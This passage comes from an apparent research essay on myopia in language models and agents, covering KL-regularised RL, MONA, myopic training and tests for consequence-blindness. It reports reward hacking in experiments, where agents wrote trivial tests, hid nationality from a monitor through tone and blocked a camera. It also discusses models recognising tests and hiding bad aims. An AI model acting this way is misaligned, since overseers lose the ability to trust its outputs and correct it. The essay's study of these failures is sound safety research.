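Predicting further ahead helps only up to a point, and the best distance depends on the problems and the size of a token. When the models read single bytes instead of word pieces, predicting eight bytes at once raised the MBPP score from 19.3% to 32.3%. The benefit was less consistent on ordinary language. Predicting four tokens slightly lowered scores on multiple-choice tests but improved summaries. On school mathematics, predicting two tokens helped after 200 billion tokens of training but hurt after 500 billion.

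These scores are indirect evidence about foresight, since a model may write better code for many reasons. Gloeckle and colleagues looked for a more specific change by training small models on children's stories and testing whether they could complete an invented name that had appeared earlier. Models that predicted two tokens learned this much better, but the advantage disappeared at about 100 million parameters. The gains on code appeared only in larger models, so induction on repeated names probably doesn't explain them.

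The training objective seems to change planning only slightly. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues call its influence weak and report that multi-token training modestly reduces myopic behaviour. Some researchers have turned to coarser targets. *LightMTP* (2026) cites two proposals from early 2026, one to predict summaries of the future text and the other to predict discrete concepts.

### Rewarding whole completions

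Reinforcement learning on a model's own completions can remove consequence-blindness, which multi-token prediction on fixed text leaves in place. Developers let the model write a whole answer, score it, and make the tokens that led to a good score more likely. They usually also penalize the model for moving away from a reference model, normally the model from before this training. A larger penalty means that a token's probability shifts less because of what tends to follow it.

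Let p(y) be the probability that the reference model gives to a completion y, q(y) the probability that the trained model gives to it, and R(y) its reward. Training aims to maximise

J(q) = Σ q(y) R(y) − β Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

where both sums run over all completions. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise. To find the best q, define

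q\*(y) = p(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives R(y) = β log [q\*(y) / p(y)] + β log Z, and putting that into the first formula gives

J(q) = β log Z − β Σ q(y) log [q(y) / q\*(y)]

The remaining sum is again a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. J is therefore highest when q equals q\*. To get the probability of a single token a after the text s, add up q\* over all the completions that continue with a:

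q\*(a | s) is proportional to p(a | s) × E[exp(R/β) | s, a]

The reference probability of each token a is multiplied by the average of exp(reward/β) over the continuations that the reference model would write after a. The results are then rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write "A" or "B". After "A", 90% of its continuations receive a penalty of 1, compared with 10% after "B". At β = 1, the multiplier for "A" is 0.1 + 0.9 × e⁻¹, or 0.43, and the multiplier for "B" is 0.9 + 0.1 × e⁻¹, or 0.94. The probability of "A" falls from 0.5 to 0.43 / (0.43 + 0.94), which is about 0.32.

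| β | Probability of "A" | Probability of the penalty after "A" |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| close to 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

The token "A" is harmless in itself. If training assigned each token only the penalty it incurs itself, it would leave the probability of "A" at 0.50 and reduce only that of the bad continuation. The drop below 0.50 therefore directly measures how much the optimum depends on later consequences. The probability of "A" never falls below 0.10, because a model that has written "A" can still avoid the penalty afterwards.

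β sets the strength of this regard for the future but not its length. In the formula, a penalty two tokens after "A" counts as much as one 200 tokens after it, provided the probabilities are the same. To shorten the horizon, developers would need a discount factor or a cutoff.

The bottom row of the table, where β is close to zero, shows why steering can be hard to detect. The optimum there is the reference model's prediction given that no penalty occurs, and "A" begins one in ten of the texts without a penalty. A prediction-myopic model that has never received a reward would also write "A" 10% of the time if it had learned from the prompt that the text contains nothing objectionable.

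The formula describes the best possible model, which real training only approximates, and β is a crude way to control safety. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) object in *MONA* that a model's distance from its reference has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. Developers who can't detect misbehaviour also have no good way to tell whether β is large enough.

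### One step at a time, with approval

Farquhar and colleagues shorten the horizon instead. Under MONA, an agent at step i chooses the action that maximises

immediate reward at step i + approval at step i

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Training uses no rewards from later steps (γ = 0), so any foresight it reinforces comes from the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove, for a simplified causal model, that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control any later state or reward, although it still has an incentive to manipulate the approval it is about to receive.

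In MONA's language-model experiments, a step is a whole response. Training credits every token in a response with the whole response's reward, so the calculation for "A" and "B" still applies inside each step. MONA enforces per-step myopia only for the step size its designers choose.

One experiment had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The first step earned reward if the tests were correct, and the second if the program passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards, but only ordinary training passed the program's reward back to the test-writing step. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with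 MONA earned less of the measured reward, but its programs did better on separate tests that it hadn't written. (The prompt told both models to be bad programmers, since the original model was already too good at these problems to leave room for improvement.)

In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. By design, the rewarded decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The model scored +1 for making the rewarded decision and −1 otherwise, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary model beat that limit, while the MONA model roughly reached it. The ordinary model had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than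 for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalised references to nationality caught almost none of this. Swapping the nationalities sharply lowered the ordinary model's score but barely changed the MONA model's.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%. Heath did not repeat the full training, so these figures confirm what the original runs produced but are not a replication.

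Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA works only because its agents never come across the trick of blocking the camera. They started with an agent that always blocked it, and MONA trained the habit away in about as many steps as it takes to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. This is good evidence that the short horizon removes the incentive itself.

Camera Dropbox is also the one experiment here that varies the horizon gradually. Farquhar and colleagues let the agent optimise its rewards over M steps and used the overseer's approval in place of all later rewards. M = 1 is MONA, and an M as long as the episode is ordinary reinforcement learning. As M increased, agents blocked the camera more often. When the experimenters added noise to the approval, agents with a very short horizon often failed the task, while agents with a somewhat longer one could complete it without blocking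 the camera. The results appear only as plots, which clearly show this middle range but give no exact threshold.

Where that range falls depends on the trick. In a variant where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons remained safe when it needed more boxes. Developers who don't know how many steps the shortest trick takes therefore can't know which M is safe.

A longer horizon doesn't guarantee more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would produce these totals. The first path has the higher reward over one step (1 against −1), the second over two steps (9 against −9), and the first again over all three. M controls how far ahead the optimisation looks, which usually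 but not always determines how well or how deceptively the agent behaves.

The approval has to be independent of results, because otherwise it restores the incentive to look further ahead. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on a frozen copy's decision after it read the rewritten application. The agent again learned to slip the nationality past the monitor, this time for the frozen copy to use, even though the optimisation was still myopic.

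Heath tested what happens when a learned model supplies the approval, as it probably would in practice. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had a single run. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails this often has little opportunity to cheat, so the result is only weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

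### What behaviour can measure

The simplest way to measure a model's time horizon is to ask it. A 2022 collection of model-written test questions by Ethan Perez and colleagues includes a set on "myopic reward" that offers choices such as a smaller sum now or a larger one later. In 2024, *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* reported making models more or less myopic by adding vectors to their hidden states. Answers to such questions mainly describe the character the model is playing, so a model could sound patient or impatient whether it is prediction-myopic or prepares heavily for later tokens.

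The InstructGPT experiment described earlier, in which most of the models avoided the letter attached to an offensive statement, was an attempt to study the mechanism more directly. The original GPT-3 models split their probability almost evenly between the letters, so the bias probably came from fine-tuning. But the experimenters came to recognise that the models could have had this bias without looking ahead. They also warned that their error bars were probably too narrow, because the prompts combined only about 32 pairs of statements with about 25 templates.

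How OpenAI trained these models is another reason for caution. The experimenters had expected reinforcement learning to produce foresight, but OpenAI clarified that it had fine-tuned most of the models on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. This is next-token training on selected text. If raters give top marks only to inoffensive answers, the selected text contains few answers that begin with the letter of the offensive statement, so a model learns to avoid that letter just by learning to predict the text. In the example with the penalty, this kind of selection gives "A" a probability of 0.10, the same as the strictest reinforcement learning.

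The experimenters planned a follow-up with two kinds of prompt, one where a bare letter would be a natural answer and one implying that the model should go on to repeat the statement. They argued that a stronger bias with the second kind would be real evidence of non-myopia, because only those prompts would commit the model to writing the offensive words once it chose the letter.

A commenter doubted this. He argued that a model told that the text contains nothing offensive should show the same bias, as should a model fine-tuned to behave as though it had been told this. He concluded that the behaviour should be called myopic in all these cases or in none. The formula for the optimum supports his argument. Suppose the offensive text follows "A" 5% of the time when a bare letter is enough and 90% of the time when the prompt implies repetition, and never follows "B".

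| Model | Probability of "A", bare letter | Probability of "A", repetition implied |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by reinforcement learning, β = 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Predictor that expects inoffensive text | 0.49 | 0.09 |

Both models show the stronger bias that the follow-up tested for. The comparison could usefully rule out that a model merely avoids letters near offensive text, but it couldn't show whether the model avoids the letter because of a reward for what comes later or because it predicts text in which such things rarely happen.

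Changing how a program picks tokens can also change how far ahead a model appears to look. Another commenter pointed to beam search, which keeps several partial texts and chooses the most probable complete one. If "A" has a probability of 0.6 and its best continuation 0.4, while "B" has 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9, a program that takes the most likely token each time starts with "A". Beam search starts with "B", because 0.4 × 0.9 is greater than 0.6 × 0.4. The second output looks more far-sighted, although the network's parameters and its computation on any given text are the same.

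The experimenters also proposed a test that uses no instructions or offensive content. Suppose the word "this" appears 10,000 times in the training data, and is followed once by a strange string of symbols and then a long run of the letter "a". A model that minimises its next-token loss should give the symbols a probability of 0.01% after "this". A model that steers towards text it can predict easily would give them a higher probability, because the run of "a"s is trivial to predict. Ordinary pretraining doesn't reward this, so a positive result would be surprising and hard to explain away. The test is hard to run because finding suitable strings means searching the enormous training sets of real models.

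## Whether the future can be removed from training completely

Blocking the cross-position gradient completely prevents the loss at a later position from adjusting an earlier position's computation through attention. This follows from how the program calculates gradients. But later text can still affect what a model computes at earlier positions through features that are immediately useful, weights that all positions share, developers' choices among trained models, and training data that models helped to write.

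### What the cut leaves behind

Breadcrumbs survive myopic training by definition, because they help predict the current token. For example, a model's guess at "orangutan" helps it choose "an". To get rid of that guess, developers would have to accept worse predictions of the article or stop later positions from reading earlier ones, which makes a model predict far worse.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that where to divide one position from the next is also a choice. They treat the weights that read an earlier hidden state as part of the later position. Treating them as part of the earlier position would give a stricter kind of myopia, so what counts as the future depends partly on this choice.

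Shared weights leave a wider opening. For a text with three predictions and a step size η, the myopic update is

change in θ = −η (∂ℓ₁/∂θ₁ + ∂ℓ₂/∂θ₂ + ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₃)

All three positions use the same parameters, so the program applies the whole sum to each position. The loss at position 3 therefore still changes what the network computes at position 1, but the update doesn't depend on whether that change helps position 3.

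Suppose a feature lowers the present loss by 0.5 at one position in ten and raises it by 0.02 at the other nine, and the network can't switch it off. The total present loss over ten positions falls by 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32, so myopic training favours the feature. At nine of the positions, the feature makes the present prediction slightly worse, so any use it has there is for later tokens. The network still satisfies Wu and colleagues' definition of myopia for shared parameters, which depends only on the sum of the present losses.

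Rofin and colleagues measured the effect of parameter sharing by giving some networks one set of parameters for the first ten positions and another set for the rest. In their simplest task, the first ten tokens are random, and the next ten are drawn from whichever tokens were most frequent among them. Tracking which token is most frequent so far doesn't help predict the random tokens. At those positions, networks with both separate parameters and myopic training had the weakest trace of this information, and restoring either parameter sharing or the cross-position gradient made the trace stronger.

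The table gives the accuracy on the first non-random token. The harder task, in the right-hand column, is the one described earlier.

| Training | Most frequent token | Token that most often followed "A" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, shared parameters | 100% | 99% |
| Ordinary, separate parameters | 100% | 100% |
| Myopic, shared parameters | 100% | 76% |
| Myopic, separate parameters | 96% | 76% |

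Sharing can spread a feature to new positions only if the feature helps with the present prediction at some position. Otherwise, myopic training gives the network no reason to learn it. The harder task requires the mark "preceded by A", which doesn't help with the present prediction at any position.

Rofin and colleagues attributed most of an Othello network's knowledge of irrelevant squares to circuit sharing, but a myopically trained network would have only part of that knowledge. Their estimate comes from an ordinary training run, in which pre-caching shaped some of the weights. When the network uses those weights at another position, the method counts the result as circuit sharing there, even though a myopic network would never have learned them. When the researchers did train an Othello network myopically, its hidden states contained much less information about the board.

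### A fixed point instead of a minimum

Ordinary training looks for the lowest total loss. Myopic training looks for parameters that predict best at the present position when the earlier positions use those same parameters. A network with a single parameter is enough to show the difference. Let x be its value at earlier positions and y its value at the present one, and let the total loss be

f(x, y) = ½(y − rx − 1)² + ½x²

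The best present value is y = 1 + rx, so r measures how strongly the best present computation depends on the earlier one. The loss term ½x² depends only on the earlier computation, and myopic training leaves it out. Ordinary training sets x = y = θ and minimises the total loss. Myopic training adjusts y slightly while holding x fixed, copies the new value to x, and repeats.

| | r = 0.5 | r = 2 |
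|---|---|---|
| Best θ for the total loss | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Total loss there | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Myopic solution | 2 | −1 |
| Total loss there | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Myopic training | approaches the solution | moves away from it |

With r = 0.5, a model that starts at the ordinary optimum has a higher total loss after myopic training moves its parameter from 0.4 to 2. The myopic solution is a fixed point, where training stops changing the parameter, but it doesn't minimize the total loss. With r = 2, a fixed point exists but training doesn't find it. When the past value is 0, the best present value is 1. When the past value is 1, the best present value is 3, and when it is 3, the best is 7. In a network with many parameters, there is generally no single function that myopic descent lowers at every step, so developers can't rely on a falling loss to show that training is approaching a myopic solution.

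Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent with the cross-position terms removed converges to a myopic solution, for some step size, under three conditions on f.

- Strong convexity: f curves upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount, so it has a single minimum.
- Smoothness: the gradient of f changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the parameters.
- Forward bias: the present loss depends more on the present parameters than on the past ones. Write H_yy for the matrix that describes how the gradient with respect to y changes when y changes, and H_xy for how it changes when x does. At x = y, the sum H_yy + H_xy must be positive definite, with a condition number below some bound ρ.

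In the example, H_yy is 1 and H_xy is −r, so forward bias requires r to be below 1. Both columns of the table satisfy the first two conditions. The proof shows that each step brings any two parameter settings closer together, by a factor of at most 1 − 1/ρ, so repeated steps must end at one point. (It treats the sum of the two matrices as symmetric, which it need not be. Without symmetry, convergence still follows if the sum stays positive by a fixed margin, though perhaps more slowly.)

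If every position has its own parameters, forward bias is unnecessary. The first position's parameters settle at their best values regardless of the other positions, the second's then settle with the first's fixed, and so on through the text. When positions share weights, an update for the current position also changes the computation at earlier positions.

Real networks provably violate strong convexity. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves every output the same, so different parameter settings have equal loss, whereas a strongly convex function has only one minimum. Smoothness over all parameter values also fails, because layers multiply one another's weights and the curvature can grow without limit. Wu and colleagues call forward bias plausible because the past acts only through attention, while the present pass also uses the feedforward layers. They report no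 measurement of it, so it remains a conjecture for real networks. They also trained their models with a more elaborate optimiser than the plain gradient descent in the theorem.

Myopic training has had mixed results in practice. GPT-2 reached a respectable loss when trained myopically. Rofin and colleagues found that their myopic Othello network trained much less stably than the ordinary one and never matched its performance. The lack of pre-caching alone could explain the lower performance. Weak forward bias might explain the instability, but so might several other things, and Rofin and colleagues don't test for it.

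Even a network that reached a myopic solution could contain computation that is useful only for later tokens. Without strong convexity, many parameter settings may make the current prediction equally well, and some of them may also compute information for later predictions. All of these settings are myopic under the definition.

### A learner that plays against its later self

In the cases so far, the network's own structure let the future influence training. Krueger and colleagues study how the learning algorithm can do the same. They consider algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs, as when a news recommender makes its users more predictable. They call an incentive for a behaviour hidden if the behaviour would improve performance but the learner would not learn it, even with unlimited capacity and training. On this view, a short horizon hides the incentive to influence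 later inputs without removing it, and a change elsewhere in the training procedure can reveal it.

Their test for reinforcement learning is a prisoner's dilemma in which the other player is the learner itself one step earlier. The learner observes nothing and receives these rewards:

| Its previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
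| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more reward now, but cooperating adds 1 to the next reward. Always cooperating therefore averages a reward of 0, while always defecting averages −½. A learner with a discount factor (γ) of zero is supposed to defect, so it fails the test if it mostly cooperates. A simple policy-gradient learner with γ = 0 almost never failed.

Q-learning with γ = 0 sometimes did. This method keeps an estimate of each action's immediate reward and usually takes the action with the higher one. In this experiment it acted at random 10% of the time. Let m be the proportion of cases in which the previous action was the same as the present one:

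estimate for defecting = ½ − m

estimate for cooperating = m − 1

If the two actions are unrelated, m is ½ and defecting looks better, with a value of 0 compared with −½ for cooperating. Above m = 0.75, cooperating looks better. The learner gives no weight to later reward, but it tends to repeat its actions, so when it cooperates it has usually cooperated on the previous step too and receives the benefit of that earlier move.

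In ten of 30 runs, the learner ended up cooperating most of the time, with its estimates for cooperating and defecting both at about −0.07. Those values imply that about 93% of cooperative moves followed cooperation and 57% of defections followed defection. A cycle probably keeps the estimates close together. A random defection after cooperation earns ½, which raises the estimate for defecting. Once that estimate is higher, the learner defects several times in a row, earns −½ each time, and goes back to cooperating. This is consistent with the proof by Bell and colleagues described earlier, which covers learners that settle on a policy. The cooperation persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

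Krueger and colleagues got this result by giving the learner an artificial memory of having been punished for defecting and setting the initial state to cooperation. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that γ = 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it gives no reason to expect failures to be common.

### How selection brings the future back

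Failures were easier to produce with an outer loop, a second process that adjusts or selects the learners. Krueger and colleagues used population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and the program replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% after every T steps. Each learner still has γ = 0, and its score is only its reward on the last step of the interval. Large populations with short intervals often came to cooperate.

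When T is greater than 1, the score arrives after some of the consequences of earlier actions, so selection can favour learners that invested in their own future. But populations also cooperated at T = 1, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated one step ago too, and so inherited a good state and scores well. This resembles the evidential reasoning in the earlier section on zero horizons, but no agent has to reason. Krueger and colleagues used controls to separate the two mechanisms. A policy-gradient outer loop that maximised the total reward of the last T steps produced cooperation only when T was above 1. Cooperation also appeared with Q-learning, which has no outer loop, so correlation can be enough to produce it.

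Prediction tasks have the same weakness. In a second test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no variance at the next step and is easy to predict. This manipulation adds at least 0.25 to the current squared error. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent did not learn it, but populations under selection often did.

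The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next reward of whichever rival takes its place. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although populations of ten with T = 1 still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the Q-learning runs, it kept cooperation from becoming the majority choice.

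Context swapping didn't work in a more realistic simulation, a news recommender whose choices change users' interests and their loyalty to the service. Selection among 20 recommenders made accuracy rise faster, but it also made users' interests shift faster and further. The extra shift appeared only at accuracies above 60%, and context swapping didn't noticeably reduce it. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the copies develop different user populations, and the best recommendations may differ between them. The simulated environment is built to shift under any algorithm, so the experiment shows that selection can speed up such a shift but doesn't show how strong the effect is on real platforms.

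For language models, the corresponding worry is a conjecture. Developers choose training settings, checkpoints and architectures by results on whole texts. If they train 20 myopic models and keep the one with the lowest total loss, they favour models that happen to compute something useful for later positions. One choice among 20 supplies only about 4.3 bits of selection, far less than the gradient removed by the cut would supply. Population-based training is stronger because it copies parameters and selects many times in one run. Selection on fixed text also can't reward steering, since the model's output doesn't affect the text. To reward steering, developers would have to select on something that the output can later affect, such as how long users stay.

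### Running the test on a language model

*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, written by one of the paper's authors in November 2023, proposes applying the test to language models. HI-ADS stands for "hidden incentives for auto-induced distributional shift". Pretraining should produce a consequence-blind model, so cooperation with its later self would be a warning that the model is not consequence-blind. But Krueger and colleagues designed the test for learning algorithms, and a trained language model has no reward to maximise until someone supplies one.

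The author considers two ways to do that. One is to describe the rewards in a prompt, which is easy, but the result may depend heavily on the wording. The other is to fine-tune the model in the game with γ = 0, which is cleaner. The author thinks that if the model still cooperated after fine-tuning, this would be fairly strong evidence that it is malign, and that developers should treat it with extreme caution.

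A commenter objected that the model may only be imitating an agent that cares about consequences. People in its training text often cooperate with their future selves, so the model's cooperation doesn't show what, if anything, the model itself is optimising. The commenter thought this was a central obstacle to all such tests. The proposed solution was to make the test so unlike the training text that imitation no longer helps, perhaps by writing it in an invented language. That would weaken imitation of particular passages, but a model could still carry over a general habit of acting like a patient person.

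Fine-tuning can also fail for an innocent reason: if the model starts out cooperating nearly every time, it rarely explores the alternative. Experimenters could check for both innocent explanations with a second version of the game in which the present action has no effect on the next round. A model that cooperates equally often in both versions is probably following a habit. It would be more worrying if the model cooperated only when its action affected the next round, although a character it was imitating could also notice the difference.

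Nobody appears to have published results from this test on a language model. The experiments by Kundu and colleagues described earlier are related, but each model played a single round against another player, and its actions did not affect its own later rewards.

### When models write the training text

Fixed human text protects against steering, but this protection weakens when models write some of the text, because a prediction can then help bring about what it predicts. Krueger and colleagues mention an algorithm that raises the price of an asset by publicly predicting that the price will rise. A prediction can also prevent what it predicts, as when a collision warning prevents a crash.

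Suppose that a model writes "an" with probability p in some context, and then trains on its own text, where "an" appears with frequency p. With the text held fixed, training leaves the prediction where it is, because the next-token loss rewards reporting the true frequency. But if the prediction also determines the next batch of text, the expected loss that the model will eventually face is

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

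which is 0.61 at p = 0.7 and falls to 0 at p = 1. A learner that took its effect on the text into account would always write the same article and always be right. The incentive to do this provably exists whenever a model's own samples become its training data. Ordinary gradient descent hides it by treating each batch as given, just as it did in Krueger and colleagues' prediction test. An outer loop that compares models after several rounds could reveal it.

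Text can become more predictable even if no model acts on that incentive. Suppose half of a new training set comes from people, who write "an" 70% of the time in a given context, and half from a model set to choose the likeliest word, which always writes "an" there. A successor trained on this mix will learn a probability of 0.85, and its expected loss on that word will be 0.42, compared with 0.61 on human text alone. The first model's behaviour made its successor's task easier, although no part of its training rewarded it for doing so.

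More speculatively, *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that consequence-blindness partly breaks down if a model thinks the correct prediction is correlated with its own behaviour. If a model believes it is predicting itself, many answers are self-consistent, and the training goal doesn't determine which one it should give. The essay reports that larger models often come to recognise that they are generating text, because generated text drifts away from anything in the training set.

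Commenters disagreed about whether models produce statements about being an AI when the prompt doesn't mention it. One doubted it, and another argued that pretraining penalises such statements unless the training text contains them. Others reported having seen it, but one wasn't allowed to share the outputs, and a promised measurement hadn't appeared when a reader later asked about it. These reports are anecdotal and concern models from 2023. Current training sets contain far more text by and about language models, which weakens the argument that pretraining penalises such statements.

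Developers could exclude model-written text, but a model trained only on human writing might still distinguish its own output from that writing. Developers could instead add more model-written text, chosen to show language models behaving well, in the hope that the model will predict the same behavior from itself. The model could then infer that it differs from the models in the data. The essay calls both remedies incomplete and says it is unclear how model-written data affects the training goal in theory or in practice.

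### What would prove that a model is myopic

The training procedure is the easiest thing to verify. Developers could show auditors that the cut was in place from the first step, that they never selected models by later outcomes, and that all the training text was older than any language model. This would establish what training rewarded, but the model could still have learned something other than that.

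Auditors could test the finished model against Wu and colleagues' definition by estimating its local myopia bonus, the accuracy it gives up on present predictions. A positive value would disprove exact myopia, but an estimate of zero wouldn't prove it, because the search for a better computation may have missed one. Another check, which takes less compute, is to measure the gradient of the present losses with the past held fixed. This gradient must be zero at a myopic solution. In a fully trained ordinary model it needn't be zero, because it only has to cancel the gradient from later losses. But a zero gradient is also compatible with a solution that is only better than its near neighbours, and real training stops before any gradient is exactly zero.

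Examining individual features doesn't settle the question either. Rofin and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that is connected with class and method definitions in code. Removing it changed later predictions over 13,000 times as much as it changed the next prediction. The feature seems to serve only later predictions, but circuit sharing could produce such a feature under myopic training too. Their method for finished models can't show where the feature came from, because it describes only the region around the final parameters.

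Behaviour is even weaker evidence, and it cannot, even in principle, settle claims about computation. In the sine task described earlier, a network with a large enough second layer could compute all ten sines when they were needed and give the same answers as one that stored them in advance, so no set of inputs, however large, would distinguish the two.

When a claim is about what a model will do, tests can at least find failures. If a model passes all 3,000 independent trials, its failure rate on similar inputs is probably below about 0.1%. But it may fail more often on different inputs, and it may pass for the wrong reason. Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner may fail to pursue an incentive because it lacks capacity or training, or by chance, which is why they made their tests so simple. That simplicity is a problem with language models because, according to the 2023 proposal,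 a capable model might recognise the game, especially since the paper describing it is probably in the training data.

Some evidence suggests that models respond to signs of being tested. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) found that the wording of a prompt changed how GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, answered the same questions. For example, praising caution in the prompt made the model give fewer confident wrong answers. The suggested mechanism, that training has taught the model to represent whether it is being evaluated, is only a conjecture.

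*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a behavioural test for changes in a model's tendencies, which the researchers checked by fine-tuning two small open models to drift by known amounts. They state that the test can't detect drift that a model hides because it recognises the test. It also missed drift because a model that reasons before answering could pass with its reasoning switched on and fail with it switched off. An auditor who tested only one setting could reach the wrong conclusion even about a model that wasn't hiding anything.

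## What partial myopia costs and what it protects against

If developers can make a model only mostly myopic, it matters whether such a model is mostly safe. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent whose only aim is to imitate a person accurately. If the agent cared about later accuracy, it might give someone a simple plan because it could then more easily imitate her carrying it out. A discount factor of zero removes this incentive, but a small positive one leaves some of it, and the agent's choice then depends on how much accuracy it would lose now and gain later by giving her the simple plan.

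Some dangers don't depend on the discount factor. An imitator might see someone buy paperclips, infer that people like acquiring them, and try to turn the universe into paperclips. The imitator has misunderstood the person, and a shorter horizon wouldn't correct that.

### Small weights and large stakes

By the earlier calculation, an agent refrains from pressing the button only if γ is above 0.1, so one with γ = 0.05 presses it and passes the test. But if the penalty rises from 10 to 30, the same agent refrains, because pressing is now worth 1 − 30 × 0.05 = −0.5. The first test showed only that the agent gave the future too little weight to change its choice when the penalty was 10.

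Suppose more generally that behaving well costs a model c now and brings it a gain R after k steps. It accepts the cost when

γᵏ R > c

The table shows how large R must be when c = 1.

| Regard for later reward | Gain after 1 step | Gain after 10 steps | Gain after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.01 | 100 | 10²⁰ | 10²⁰⁰ |
| γ = 0.1 | 10 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| γ = 0.5 | 2 | 1,024 | about 10³⁰ |
| γ = 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.9 | about 38,000 |
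| Weight of 0.01 on all later reward | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Delay gives a lot of protection at low discount factors, but every entry is finite, so any γ above zero protects only against gains below some bound. Deployment is the worrying case because a very large gain can make up for a small chance of getting it. If the gain has probability q, the condition becomes γᵏqR > c. At γ = 0.01, a 1% chance of a gain at the next step is worth a sacrifice of 1 when R exceeds 10,000.

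Whether a model with bad aims benefits from hiding them depends as much on what it gives up now as on what it gains later. It may give up very little by behaving well in training if its aims and the training reward mostly favour the same actions. If it gives up 0.001 instead of 1, then at γ = 0.01 it needs a gain of just over 0.1 at the next step, instead of just over 100, to make hiding its aims worthwhile. Developers who rely on a short horizon therefore also need situations in which such a model would have to give up a lot to hide its aims.

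The bottom row of the table describes a model that is mostly myopic in a different way. It gives almost all its weight to the present and 1% to everything later, without discounting by distance. Delay therefore offers no protection, since a gain of just over 100 is enough at any distance. Redwood Research's worry about a mostly myopic AI with a small long-term goal fits this row better than the others.

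The degree of myopia a discount factor produces also depends on the length of a step. Even a γ of 0.999 per token compounds to about 0.37 over an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.00005 over ten such answers.

If an agent can't value any outcome above some maximum, a small enough discount factor γ guarantees that it won't accept a given loss now for a later gain. With a maximum of 1,000 and a loss of 1, any γ below 0.001 is small enough. But developers would have to know both the model's maximum and how much it values the loss, and they have no established way to measure either.

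### Why the myopia gap is not a discount factor

Ordinary pretraining gives full weight to every later loss in the same text, so γ = 1 whatever the model or the text. GPT-2's myopia gap of 0.12 therefore doesn't imply a small γ. The size of the gap depends on how much preparation can improve later predictions. Training weighted later and present losses equally in both the coin-flip example and the sine task, but the gap is zero in the coin-flip example when the shared part has room for both flips, and very large in the sine task.

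We also can't infer γ, the weight on later losses, by comparing how much a model's present loss rises with how much its later losses fall. By the earlier estimates, GPT-2's loss on the present token rises by about 0.02 and its later losses fall by about 0.14, seven times as much. If every tradeoff in the network had this ratio, training with any γ above one seventh would favour the same tradeoffs. To estimate γ, experimenters would need to find tradeoffs whose ratio is just too low for the network to make them.

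Even that estimate would only measure how much a model prepares for later parts of a fixed text, which a consequence-blind model can also do. The button tests whether an agent chooses actions for the sake of later rewards, so its threshold of 0.1 has no equivalent in a measurement of next-token loss.

### Simpler computation and simpler training

The first proposed benefit of partial myopia is that it could make a forward pass, meaning one run through the network's layers at one position, easier to interpret. A researcher who finds an unfamiliar feature at a comma in an ordinary transformer has to consider every later position that might use it. If training had optimized the computation at each position only for that position's prediction, she could start by asking how the feature helps predict the next token.

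Full myopia would only partly simplify an interpretability researcher's work. Because positions share weights, the model would still compute some features that have no use at the current position, and later positions would still read features computed for the current prediction. Partial myopia would help her less, because a few features that prepare for later text might survive, and she couldn't assume that a given feature wasn't one of them just because most weren't.

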